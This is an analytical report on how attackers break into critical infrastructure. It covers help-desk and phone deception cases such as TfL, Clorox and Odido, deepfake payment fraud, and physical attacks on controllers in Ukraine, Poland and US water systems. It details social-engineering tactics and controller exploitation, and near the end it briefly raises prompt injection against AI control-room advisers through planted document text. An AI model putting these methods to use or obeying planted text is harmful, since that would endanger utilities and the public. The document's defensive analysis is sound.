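If a program gains n new flaws a year and a share r of its existing flaws is fixed each year, the number of flaws eventually settles at n/r. In an invented example, a program that gains 100 flaws a year and has a tenth of its existing ones fixed would hold steady at 1,000. If AI raised the share fixed to a half, the total would fall to 600 after one year and 250 after four, and would approach 200. But if AI also helped programmers write so much more code that they added 300 flaws a year, the total would settle at 600. For an old controller that nobody updates, r is close to zero, so existing flaws remain.

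Flaws can become rarer without becoming harder to find. If only a fifth as many remain, finding each one might take five times as much searching. But if AI has also cut the effort of searching by nine-tenths, finding one takes half the effort it did before. Technical attack becomes harder only if flaws disappear faster than searching gets easier. The curl result suggests that this can happen in a small amount of very well-maintained code, while Zero Energy suggests that it had not happened by late 2026 in at least one carefully secured network. But that network was unusual because it used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

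For now, technical attack on most infrastructure is getting easier, and so is deception, so operators should expect more of both. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

If flaws do become scarce, they will become scarce first in browsers, phones and office software, which vendors can update within days. A gang that can no longer break into a billing clerk's laptop would then have good reason to phone the clerk. But if the gang wanted to stop the pumps, it might still be able to attack the old controllers and protocols.

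Weak settings and leaked passwords would remain even if software had no flaws. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they used basic methods such as exposed login details. An attacker who finds a password on a public server doesn't need to exploit a software flaw or trick an employee.

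## Incidents in which staff were deceived into giving access

Many attackers in the best-documented cases simply telephoned a company, claimed to be an employee who couldn't log in, and asked for help. Police, prosecutors and some victims have since published much about how the calls went. Criminal cases take years, so most of the detail is about attacks from 2023 and 2024, and only a little is about 2026.

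### Help desks

An employee who has lost both a password and a phone has few ways to prove their identity when calling the help desk, so the agent has to rely on details such as a staff number. An attacker who persuades the agent gets past both the password and MFA in one call.

Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking group, specialises in such calls. Its members often pose as employees or contractors to get IT help desks to give them access, then steal data for ransom, according to Krebs' *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (2025). In September 2023 the group disrupted the Las Vegas casinos of MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Caesars told US regulators that the intruders had deceived a company that provided its IT support. In June 2025 the FBI warned that the group had moved on to retailers and airlines. In July British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20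 over attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. American prosecutors allege 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and at least $115 million in ransoms, according to Krebs' *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026).

One of the group's victims was Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport. Two members, then aged 17 and 18, got into its systems on 31 August 2024 and stayed until 3 September. *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026) cites an officer of Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) as saying that they had obtained parts of some employees' login details from criminal marketplaces and used social engineering to request a reset of the second login factor. It took them several attempts. They then gave themselves wider access and streamed some of their progress to a live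 audience.

Dial-a-Ride, a bus service for disabled people, lost its booking system, and travel apps lost live Underground times, but the attack did not directly affect the transport network. The NCA put the cost of losses and recovery at £29 million, and TfL said it had lost another £10 million in income. More than 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person. The NCA also estimated that a complete shutdown of the network could have cost the economy up to £56 billion, though to cause one the pair would presumably have had to get from office systems to the ones that run trains.

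Both men pleaded guilty and in July 2026 received sentences of five and a half years. One also admitted conspiring to hack two American health-care providers, SSM Health and Sutter Health, in September 2024. The judge thought the TfL attack was motivated partly by "selfish bravado" as well as money, so financial motives would not fully explain why they chose a transport operator.

Clorox's lawsuit against the IT contractor Cognizant gives an unusually detailed account of how a help desk can fail, although Clorox makes cleaning products and does not operate infrastructure. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* sets out the allegations. On 11 August 2023, a caller asked Cognizant's agent to reset an employee's password for Okta, a login service. The agent asked him to connect to the company's private network first. Insurance Journal's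 *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript in which a caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect." The agent reset both passwords, then reset the MFA when the caller said it wasn't working.

According to Clorox, the caller rang twice more that day about the same employee. He got a second MFA reset and a second Okta reset, and had the phone number for text-message codes changed. He used the account to study the network and picked out an employee in IT security. He then called twice more and got that employee's MFA reset, which gave him an account with privileged access.

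Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset a login without checking the caller's identity. From January 2023, Cognizant's agents were supposed to send callers to a verification tool or, if it was down, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. They were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after a reset. Clorox alleges that the agents did none of this. Cognizant replied that it had reasonably performed the "narrow scope of help desk services" Clorox hired it for, and blamed Clorox's own "inept" security.

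Clorox says it found the intruder after three hours but still had to take nearly all its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It claims $380 million in damages, including $49 million for repairs. These are one side's allegations. Recordings could show what the agents said but would leave open how much blame Clorox bears for having a help desk that could replace every part of a login over the phone. The backup questions were also weak, since anyone who looked up Clorox's staff on a networking site might have learned a manager's name and guessed a username.

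Other criminals use the same method to steal smaller sums. Okta's *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* describes callers who ask for a password reset, register their own MFA device and change the bank account that receives the employee's wages. Okta sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The scheme requires no ransom negotiation or special interest in the victim. If an engineer at a water plant used one account for both payroll and remote access, a thief who only wanted a month's salary could also gain remote access to the plant.

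### Telephone companies

A caller to Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, posed as the IT department. After a first suspicious call to customer service, the company told staff to look out for fraud, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026). The attackers got in with another call the next day, 6 February 2026.

Dutch police say the caller used so much internal terminology that the employee believed he was a colleague. Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026) reports that the caller said a problem required logging in to an internal system, then led the employee to a copy of the login page. The employee entered a username and password there and then passed on the verification code, which defeated the MFA.

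The attackers took Odido customers' names, addresses, bank account numbers and identity-document details (SecurityWeek, *Dutch Carrier Odido Discloses Data Breach Impacting 6 Million*). NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 6.2 million. The gang, ShinyHunters, demanded €1 million, and the customers' details later appeared online (Darroch, 2026, *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack*). In September, Dutch police arrested a previously convicted hacker in the investigation (Waqas, 2026, *Previously Convicted Dutch Hacker Arrested in ShinyHunters Odido Probe*), but the arrest does not establish his guilt.

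An early report, Total Telecom's *Hackers pose as IT department to break into Odido's systems*, differs on some points. It cites anonymous sources who said employees first fell for phishing emails and the callers then persuaded them to approve a login. It also says these employees may have worked for an outside call centre. If so, the company's warning may have been slow to reach them, although nobody has shown that a delay is why the warning failed.

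Odido lost its customers' data, but deceived telecoms staff can also expose other organisations. According to US prosecutors, one of the TfL attackers helped run an online channel whose members phished employees of major mobile networks in the United States and Britain by phone call and text message. With those employees' logins, the group could redirect a customer's phone number to its own device and receive the customer's calls and texts, including one-time login codes. An engineer at a water plant might therefore follow every security rule and still lose control of an account because a phone company employee was deceived.

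### Engineers and suppliers

Hackers who work for governments can spend longer on each person. One such group, which Dragos calls PYROXENE, runs supply-chain campaigns that last for years and uses fake LinkedIn recruiter profiles to approach people who work in operations. Its targets are in aviation, aerospace, defence and shipping, in the United States, western Europe, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Dragos sees substantial technical overlap between the group and activity that the US government attributes to a cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

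A fake recruiter gets around several protections at once. The messages arrive in a private account, where the employer's email filter can't check them. An engineer who is thinking of leaving has good reason to hide the conversation from colleagues, who might have noticed something odd. Because recruiters normally ask about past work, a question about which controllers a plant uses and how they connect to the office network may not seem strange.

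In June 2025, PYROXENE attacked Israeli targets with data-destroying malware. The attack may not have involved a fake recruiter, since the group often starts from access that another group, PARASITE, has already gained. The fake-recruiter campaign shows that a capable group considers operations staff worth deceiving, but evidence linking a particular conversation to particular damage is missing.

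KAMACITE gains access for ELECTRUM, and Dragos holds the two groups responsible for Ukraine's power cuts in 2015 and 2016. KAMACITE reportedly spent weeks at a time approaching more than 25 Ukrainian industrial suppliers, then extended its campaign to suppliers elsewhere in Europe.

KAMACITE also works without deceiving anyone. From March to July 2025, it scanned industrial devices in the United States, including operators' displays, motor drives, meters and the cellular gateways that connect them. SYLVANITE, the access specialist that Dragos found inside American electricity and water utilities, got in through flaws in Ivanti software and then collected login details. Utilities rarely appear among the cases of deceived staff, perhaps partly because attackers have had easier ways in and partly because utilities publish little about their break-ins.

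### Employers

The North Korean IT workers described earlier get their access by being hired. In July 2024 the American security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer. He had applied under a stolen American identity, with a stock photograph altered using AI, and passed four video interviews. He also passed a background check, which confirmed that the identity was real but not that it belonged to him. He started loading malicious software as soon as his company laptop arrived, and KnowBe4's security team noticed and isolated the machine within half an hour.

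Most employers take much longer to notice. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 cases, North Korean IT workers had gone undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds. Security software flags unusual behaviour, but logging in every morning and copying code is normal for a remote programmer. Workers who only want the salary also have a reason not to cause trouble. For a utility, four months of legitimate access to control programs would be a serious exposure even if the person never used it for anything beyond the job.

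### Finance staff

Payment frauds provide the clearest evidence of AI-assisted deception. Early in 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. He suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. Arup said the fraud had not compromised its internal systems.

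A much larger case reached the American courts in November 2026. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged three people over the theft of about $129 million. The charges are unproven, and extradition from Spain and Britain is pending. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly used AI to imitate the voices or images of executives and lawyers between 2024 and 2026. The Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence" but doesn't name the tools.

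Palmer (2026), in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, describes how the calls allegedly worked. Someone posing as the chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal and told them to contact lawyers at a large international firm. The lawyers were also impostors, and they supplied the payment instructions. The victims included a British financial technology company that lost over $11.5 million and a health-care group in Missouri that lost $4.8 million. An employee who felt uneasy could check with the false lawyers and be reassured, so a second opinion protects the company only if the employee chooses whom to ask.

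These employees gave away money rather than access. A hospital group that loses $4.8 million may have to cut spending, but its computers keep working and its doctors can still read patients' records. Deepfakes have therefore worked against accounts departments, which Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) names as frequent targets of the scheme. The evidence that deepfakes can get attackers into a utility's network is much weaker.

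### What the attackers relied on

In most of the cases in which attackers gained access to computers, they did so through account recovery. At TfL and Clorox they didn't need to defeat the MFA, because someone at the company could reset it. A login is therefore no more secure than the procedure for replacing it. An engineer's remote login is especially valuable to attackers. In 73 per cent of all the incidents that Dragos has handled, the intruders used compromised logins for remote-access services or for the computers through which staff pass from one network to another. Some of those logins will have come from leaks or software flaws, but attackers can also get them by asking staff.

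Caesars and Clorox also used outside contractors for support, and Odido may have used them for customer service. A contractor's agent may serve several companies and know hardly any of the callers, and the dispute between Clorox and Cognizant shows how easily each side can regard security as the other's responsibility. But many large companies outsource their help desks, so a few cases can't show that outsourced agents are easier to deceive. Showing that would require a comparison with calls to in-house agents, and nobody has published one.

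Attackers use urgency less consistently than security advice tends to suggest. It matters in the payment frauds, where the supposed boss wants money at once and in secret. Krebs also describes criminals who used hacked police email accounts to demand customer data from technology companies, claiming that lives were at stake and that a court order would take too long. But in the recording that police released, the Odido caller tells the employee that there is nothing to worry about. The person who rang Cognizant, if the transcripts are accurate, sounded like any employee who had forgotten a password. Staff who have learned to listen for pressure might find nothing suspicious in either call.

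The attackers nearly always used a channel that the victim already trusted for that purpose. Employees do ring the help desk about passwords, just as IT departments ask people to log in, recruiters write on LinkedIn, and lawyers send payment instructions. An unusual request or channel invites questions, but here both were normal and only the requester's identity was false.

Persistence helped as well. If each call has a chance p of success and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of n calls succeeds is:

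chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If help-desk agents wrongly granted a reset in 10 per cent of calls (an invented figure), an attacker who rang ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of getting in. Training that halved the error rate would reduce this to 40 per cent. Freezing the account after two refusals would reduce it to 19 per cent, even if agents made as many errors as before. The attacker could then try another employee's name, as the Clorox intruder allegedly did after getting what they could from the first account, so the help desk would also have to notice repeated failed requests across accounts. At TfL the attackers failed several times before they succeeded, and the help desk could have warned its agents after each refusal.

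### How many of these attacks needed AI

The public accounts of the Scattered Spider calls, the Clorox calls, the Odido call and the PYROXENE campaign contain no evidence that the attackers used AI. There is some evidence that the Odido caller's voice was not AI-generated. Police broadcast it in September so that the public could identify him, and pointed out his habit of adding the word "hoor" to his sentences. They are unlikely to have done this if they thought a computer had produced the voice. AI could still have helped with the research or the fake login page.

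Attackers had little reason to clone a voice when calling a help desk. An agent at a company with thousands of employees has probably never spoken to the employee being impersonated, so any confident voice of roughly the right age will do. Deepfakes appear in attacks on finance staff, who may have heard their boss speak many times, so an unfamiliar voice would ruin the deception.

A small utility is closer to the second situation. At a water plant with 40 employees, the person who resets passwords knows the engineer and would probably notice a stranger's voice. This familiarity has protected small organisations at no cost, but voice cloning could remove that protection if attackers think it worth the effort to collect recordings of a plant engineer. Language has offered similar protection. The Odido caller spoke Dutch and knew the company's jargon, which few foreign criminals could have managed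 on the telephone. Software that speaks fluent Dutch would let many more of them try.

It is harder to judge whether the payment frauds depended on AI. Criminals impersonated executives by email long before deepfakes existed, and they might have stolen some of the $129 million without them. At Arup, however, the employee doubted the email until the video call, so AI probably made the difference. The false employee at KnowBe4 might have been hired using an ordinary stolen photograph, since he appeared in the interviews himself.

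AI was probably decisive in one of these cases and may have been in several of the payment frauds, but the attackers who got into computer systems seem to have needed only a telephone and some preparation. The evidence is also old. The TfL case took almost two years to reach sentencing, and any help-desk attacks that used the automated callers of 2026 may not be public until 2028. Attackers who already succeed with human callers may adopt AI mainly to make more calls, in which case each call will look much like the ones described here.

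### Whether a better procedure would have stopped them

Most of the attackers would have had a harder time against fairly simple rules, though each rule has a weakness.

| Case | Rule that might have stopped it | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clorox | Verify identity before any reset | Clorox says it had this rule and agents ignored it |
| TfL | Freeze the account after repeated reset requests | Locks out some genuine employees |
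| Odido | Hang up and ring IT on the internal number | Staff may not bother if the caller seems to be a colleague |
| Fake recruiters | Never discuss plant systems or open work files for a recruiter | The employer can't see private conversations |
| False employees | Meet new staff in person before giving them access | Expensive for remote jobs |
| Payment frauds | Confirm large transfers with someone the employee already knows | A supposed chief executive may forbid it |

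The Clorox claim is the best reason to doubt that written rules are enough. If its allegations are true, Clorox had a sensible written procedure and met weekly with the contractor's managers about it, but the contractor's agents still reset logins for anyone who asked. Such a procedure works only if agents follow it on every call, including the hundreds each week from real employees who find the questions annoying. A system that blocked resets until the check was complete would have depended less on the agent.

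Odido warned its staff after the first call, but apparently left them able to give away everything an attacker needed. One failure doesn't prove that warnings are useless, since other employees may have hung up on calls that nobody reported. But the warning could keep attackers out only if every employee recognised the deception.

TfL later used the strictest procedure, making more than 27,000 people reset their passwords in person. If it had earlier required in-person resets for the few employees whose second login factor someone was repeatedly trying to reset by phone, the two teenagers would have had to impersonate them at an office.

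## Attacks that reached physical equipment and how they began

Most of the deceived employees described so far gave away data, money or office logins. Attacks that shut off power, stopped a turbine or disabled a pump's controller are rarer, and few are known to have started with a deceived employee. These physical attacks are the best test of the premise that deceiving a person is enough to disrupt infrastructure.

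### From an email to a blackout

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for several hours. It was the first power cut publicly attributed to a cyberattack. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reconstructs it from public sources. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information.)

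The attackers began by sending spear phishing emails to office and IT staff. The emails seemed to come from a trusted source and had Word or Excel files attached. Anyone who opened a file saw a message encouraging them to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Enabling them installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that gave the attackers access to the computer. Investigators saw no exploit code in the incident, so this route depended on an employee enabling macros.

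But the employees who opened these files worked in the office network, away from the systems that switch the power. After the click, the attackers still had to do most of the work:

1. **Steal logins.** They recorded keystrokes to collect passwords and went after the directory system that decides who may log in to what.
2. **Find a way into OT.** Virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections, led from the office network to the control network. They apparently required no second proof of identity, so a stolen password was enough.
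3. **Learn the controls.** The three companies managed their grids with three different systems, and the attackers had to learn how to operate each one.
4. **Prepare to obstruct repairs.** They wrote malicious firmware, the built-in software of a device, for the converters that pass commands to substations. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that they tested their tools beforehand. At one company or more, they also reprogrammed the backup power supply to fail during the blackout.
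5. **Open the breakers.** They took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and used the operators' own screens to disconnect substations.
6. **Delay the recovery.** They loaded the malicious firmware, wiped computers and jammed a call centre with thousands of calls.

The usual count of at least 27 substations across the three companies must be too low, because one company alone reported losing 30.

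The attackers seem to have got in more than six months before the blackout. Using AI to write their emails would have saved them perhaps a few hours. AI help with the control systems or the firmware could have saved them much more time, but it would have made the technical part of the attack easier, not the deception.

The same phishing campaign reached many other Ukrainian organisations, but only these three distributors lost power. The attackers may not have wanted a blackout anywhere else, but the campaign still shows that a click achieves little without the later steps. The email was only the first step, and another method could have replaced it. SANS and E-ISAC warned in 2016 that the next attackers might call the help desk instead, or use a technical exploit that doesn't require deceiving anyone.

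The distributors restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Two months later they were still running their networks with some restrictions because the attackers had ruined the converters.

### Controllers that anyone could reach

Attackers can skip nearly all of this if a controller is connected to the internet. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (IRGC) began attacking PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics, which many water plants use. The Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, was an early victim, according to WaterISAC (2023), the water industry's security information centre. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), which the agency updated a year later, counts at least 75 compromised devices in the United States by January 2024, at least 34 of them in water and wastewater.

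The devices were reachable from the internet and had the factory password or none. The attackers replaced each controller's program with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the controller no longer controlled anything. They also renamed the devices, changed the port number used to reach them and blocked new uploads, which made it harder for engineers to reconnect. The displays showed an anti-Israel message instead of readings.

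This attack was scalable in Herley's sense because the attackers wrote a program for each model of controller and could reuse it on every device of that model. The attackers in Ukraine had to learn three control systems to attack three companies. The attack was also crude, since an empty program stops a controller whether it runs a critical pump or a minor one. The attackers could therefore do harm without understanding the plant, but they had little control over how much. CISA notes that several of the group's earlier claims about attacks in Israel were false, so its own claims are poor evidence of what it achieved.

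More recent attackers have taken more care. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning updated in July, describes attacks on exposed controllers made by Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The attackers used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to the controllers, copy their programs and change them. At one victim, the altered program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Other changes disabled shutdowns and alarms, so a system could become unsafe without the operators knowing.

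Copying the program from an exposed controller gives attackers some of the knowledge they might otherwise have to get from an engineer. A fake recruiter might need weeks of conversation to learn how a plant's pumps work together, but much of that information may already be in the program file.

The attacks on Minnesota's water systems came a few days after the July update. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the wave affected utilities in at least 12 states and that some lost water pressure or had flooding. Officials in Clayton County, Georgia, told residents to boil their water, then restored service within a few hours, after tests showed it was safe. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, however, says CISA reported no significant disruption to water service. Both accounts can be right if the failures were local and short. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos,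 said he couldn't recall so many targets "at once with operational impact", according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of July that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The published accounts describe controllers that outsiders could reach, and none mentions an employee being deceived.

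### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

Every affected farm had a combined firewall and VPN gateway that faced the internet and allowed logins without MFA. Once inside, the attackers found controllers that still had their factory passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

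The attack is also a rough test of how much a password matters. On some farms, the computer that displayed the substation's status had a default password, and the attackers logged in and destroyed its data. On farms where someone had changed the password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

The attackers reset the gateways, which erased the logs, so how they first got in is unknown. Some gateways had previously had serious software flaws, and companies in the industry often use the same password at several sites. The report contains no evidence of phishing or a deceptive phone call, but a contractor might have given away a shared password without anyone finding out.

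At the large heat plant, intruders had been active for months and had stolen the database of user accounts. They then tried to wipe the company's computers, but security software stopped the malicious program after it had started running on more than 100 machines. The intruders did not interrupt the heat supply, despite their deep access to the office network.

The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm. A mobile router there had a SIM card for a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. Devices on this network could connect to one another, although most had no reason to. The attackers scanned the network, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password, and used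 it to get into the plant's OT.

The attacker had failed to log in to the plant's own firewall but no longer needed to get past it. After a week of exploring, the attacker switched several Siemens controllers to "stop" and set passwords on them to keep the engineers out. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups while the attacker was still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The shutdown came 11 days after the attacker began scanning the mobile network, although the preparations at the wind farm may have taken longer.

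Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that morning, and the company first assumed that their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. If the plant had been the only target, the shutdown might have been recorded as human error.

Researchers disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. According to Sivesind (2026) in *OT/ICS Report*, Dragos names ELECTRUM, one of the groups it blames for the Ukrainian blackouts. If Dragos is right, attackers who relied on phishing in 2015 were using exposed devices ten years later, the opposite of what the forecast predicts. Two operations by one group are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that experienced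 attackers use whichever method of entry is available.

### What AI contributed

The signs of AI in these cases are all in the technical part of the attacks. At the Polish manufacturer, the attackers used a script to destroy files. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote one function in the script, partly because the comments in the code made no sense. The function overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

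In August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers are using AI to write scripts against the widely used Siemens S7 controllers. The attackers find exposed devices through internet scanning services and get in through known flaws or weak passwords. Their scripts can then read and change the controller's memory and program. The agencies think the attackers are testing their methods and preparing for later disruption, but report no physical effect so far.

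The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for such tools. They publish no comparison with attackers who work without AI, and the scripts rely on a free software library that already handles communication with the controllers. AI may therefore have helped the attackers more with adapting scripts to different controller models than with gaining basic access. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant suggests what could follow. The controllers that stopped there belong to three of the series named in the American warning, and CERT Polska mentions no AI in that part of the attack. Skilled attackers could already do this, so the main danger may be that less skilled attackers will soon be able to do it too.

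*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, whose company tests the security of industrial systems, as saying that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also said that many operators don't know their controllers are exposed, because an outside vendor connected them. Training the operator's staff to recognise fake emails would not secure such a connection.

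The scripts imitate ordinary monitoring software, and in Poland the attackers named a new firewall rule "Microsoft Update". These disguises are also meant to fool people, but only after the attacker has got in. Unlike social engineering, which needs somebody to act, they work if a defender does nothing.

### Colonial Pipeline and Oldsmar

Two American incidents from 2021 are harder to classify. Colonial Pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office network computer, and the company shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour. It stayed shut for five days, and petrol stations ran dry in several states. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

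The gang had logged in to an old VPN account that didn't require MFA. Mandiant, which investigated, found the password in a batch of leaked passwords and saw no evidence that anyone had phished the employee who used the account. The employee may have used the same password on another service that was later hacked. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the password was complicated, so it would have been hard to guess. Under Verizon's definitions, this would count as credential abuse and as part of the human element, although nobody is known to have been deceived.

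There is also no evidence that the gang reached the pipeline's controls. Managers stopped the pipeline because they couldn't be sure that the malicious software would stay in the office network. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that breaking into office computers with a password, whether leaked as in this case or phished, was enough to interrupt the fuel supply of a large region.

In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that someone had taken remote control of a computer at the water plant in the small city of Oldsmar and raised the set point for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator reportedly saw the cursor move and immediately set the level back. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change.

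The story became a standard example of an attack on a water supply. Two years later, the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said the employee credited with catching the intruder had probably made the change by accident. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. Shakeel's description of Oldsmar as a case of "simple human mistakes" may therefore be right, although the article didn't mean an accidental change by an employee. The shared password and old software were real weaknesses, but perhaps nobody exploited them.

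The incident that officials at Oldsmar treated as an attack may have been an employee's mistake. Staff at the Polish heat plant made the opposite error, attributing the effects of an attack to a contractor's mistake. Such errors are easy to make when a plant keeps few records of who changed what, so any count of physical attacks could be too high or too low.

### The cases compared

| Case | First step | Was anyone deceived? | Link from office network to controllers | Physical effect |
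|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Phishing email | Yes, office or IT staff | VPNs, apparently without MFA | About 225,000 customers lost power for hours |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Unclear, perhaps an employee's mistake | No evidence | Remote-control software, if there was an intruder | Lye set point changed briefly, no harm to the water |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Leaked password for a VPN without MFA | None known | No evidence that the gang crossed it | Managers shut the pipeline for five days |
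| Unitronics controllers, 2023–24 | Exposed device with a factory password or none | No | Not needed | Controllers stopped working as intended |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Exposed gateway without MFA | None known | Not needed | Contact lost, generation unaffected |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | VPN accounts without MFA | None known | No attack on controllers reported | None |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Exposed gateway at a wind farm | None known | Not needed, as the attacker used a private mobile network | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly |
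| US water systems, July 2026 | Exposed controllers | None reported | Not needed | Some lost pressure or flooded |
| Siemens S7 controllers, August 2026 | Exposed controllers | None reported | Not needed | None reported |

### When deceiving someone is enough

Only the Ukrainian attack is known to have begun with a deceived employee, but these cases cannot show how often physical attacks begin that way. Government agencies tend to issue warnings when many organisations share the same weak device, and have less reason to when a caller deceives an engineer at one utility. In Poland, the attackers also destroyed much of the evidence of how they got in.

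Deceiving a control-room operator could be enough on its own to disrupt operations, but none of these attacks clearly happened that way. Deception can also be enough if the company cannot or will not operate without its office network. Colonial is the best evidence for this, even though its attackers used a leaked password. At the town's water plant, an intruder who phished the billing clerk might interrupt only the billing if the pumps and chlorine dosing could safely continue while the office computers were down.

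Where controllers are behind other barriers, deception is one of several steps in an attack, and how much it achieves depends on who is deceived. In Ukraine, the attackers first deceived office staff and then had to find their own way into OT. A caller who persuaded the help desk to reset an engineer's remote login could skip much of that search but would still have to learn how to operate the plant.

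Attackers who can reach an exposed controller do not need to deceive anyone. Their way in may also be outside the plant, as when the attacker at the smaller Polish heat plant came in through a wind farm. Operators should therefore look for such connections before they conclude that their staff are the weak link. Once operators have closed them, attackers will have more reason to try deceiving an engineer by phone. The forecast that attackers will turn to people may therefore come true first at the utilities with the best-secured equipment.

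## Deceiving operators and the AI systems that advise them

In most of the cases described so far, attackers used deception to gain access, which they then had to use themselves. An attacker can also deceive someone into making a harmful decision. A caller who persuades the water plant's operator to raise the chlorine dose needs no password or connection to the plant's network. MFA and firewalls don't help, because the operator is entitled to change the dose, and the plant's records will show a normal command from an authorized user.

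Attackers can put false readings on a display, give staff false instructions, or send the public false messages. If the control room uses AI software to advise the operator, an attacker might manipulate that too. The evidence ranges from real incidents to conjecture.

| Form of deception | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False readings | Replayed sensor data at an Iranian uranium plant | Happened, though the damage is uncertain |
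| False instructions | Impostor on an air traffic control frequency | Happened, with little harm |
| False instructions | Imitated call from a grid dispatcher | Conjecture |
| False messages to the public | Fake discounts on electricity | Survey and computer simulation |
| Wrong advice from a machine | Pilots and radiologists who follow a faulty aid | Experiments |
| AI adviser manipulated by an attacker | Planted text in a maintenance document | Demonstrated on a consumer product, conjecture for infrastructure |

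### False readings

Stuxnet was malicious software that interfered with the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used Stuxnet's code and pictures of the plant to reconstruct how it worked.

The earlier of its two attacks raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It ran on industrial controllers that each managed up to 984 centrifuges. The software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. The alarms and control-room screens received the replayed readings, so everything seemed normal to the operators, who only had to leave the process running for the attack to work.

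Langner thinks the aim was to wear out the centrifuges' rotors early. Destroying hundreds at once would have led engineers to the cause. Scattered failures would have looked normal, because centrifuges broke so often at Natanz that the screens routinely showed some out of service.

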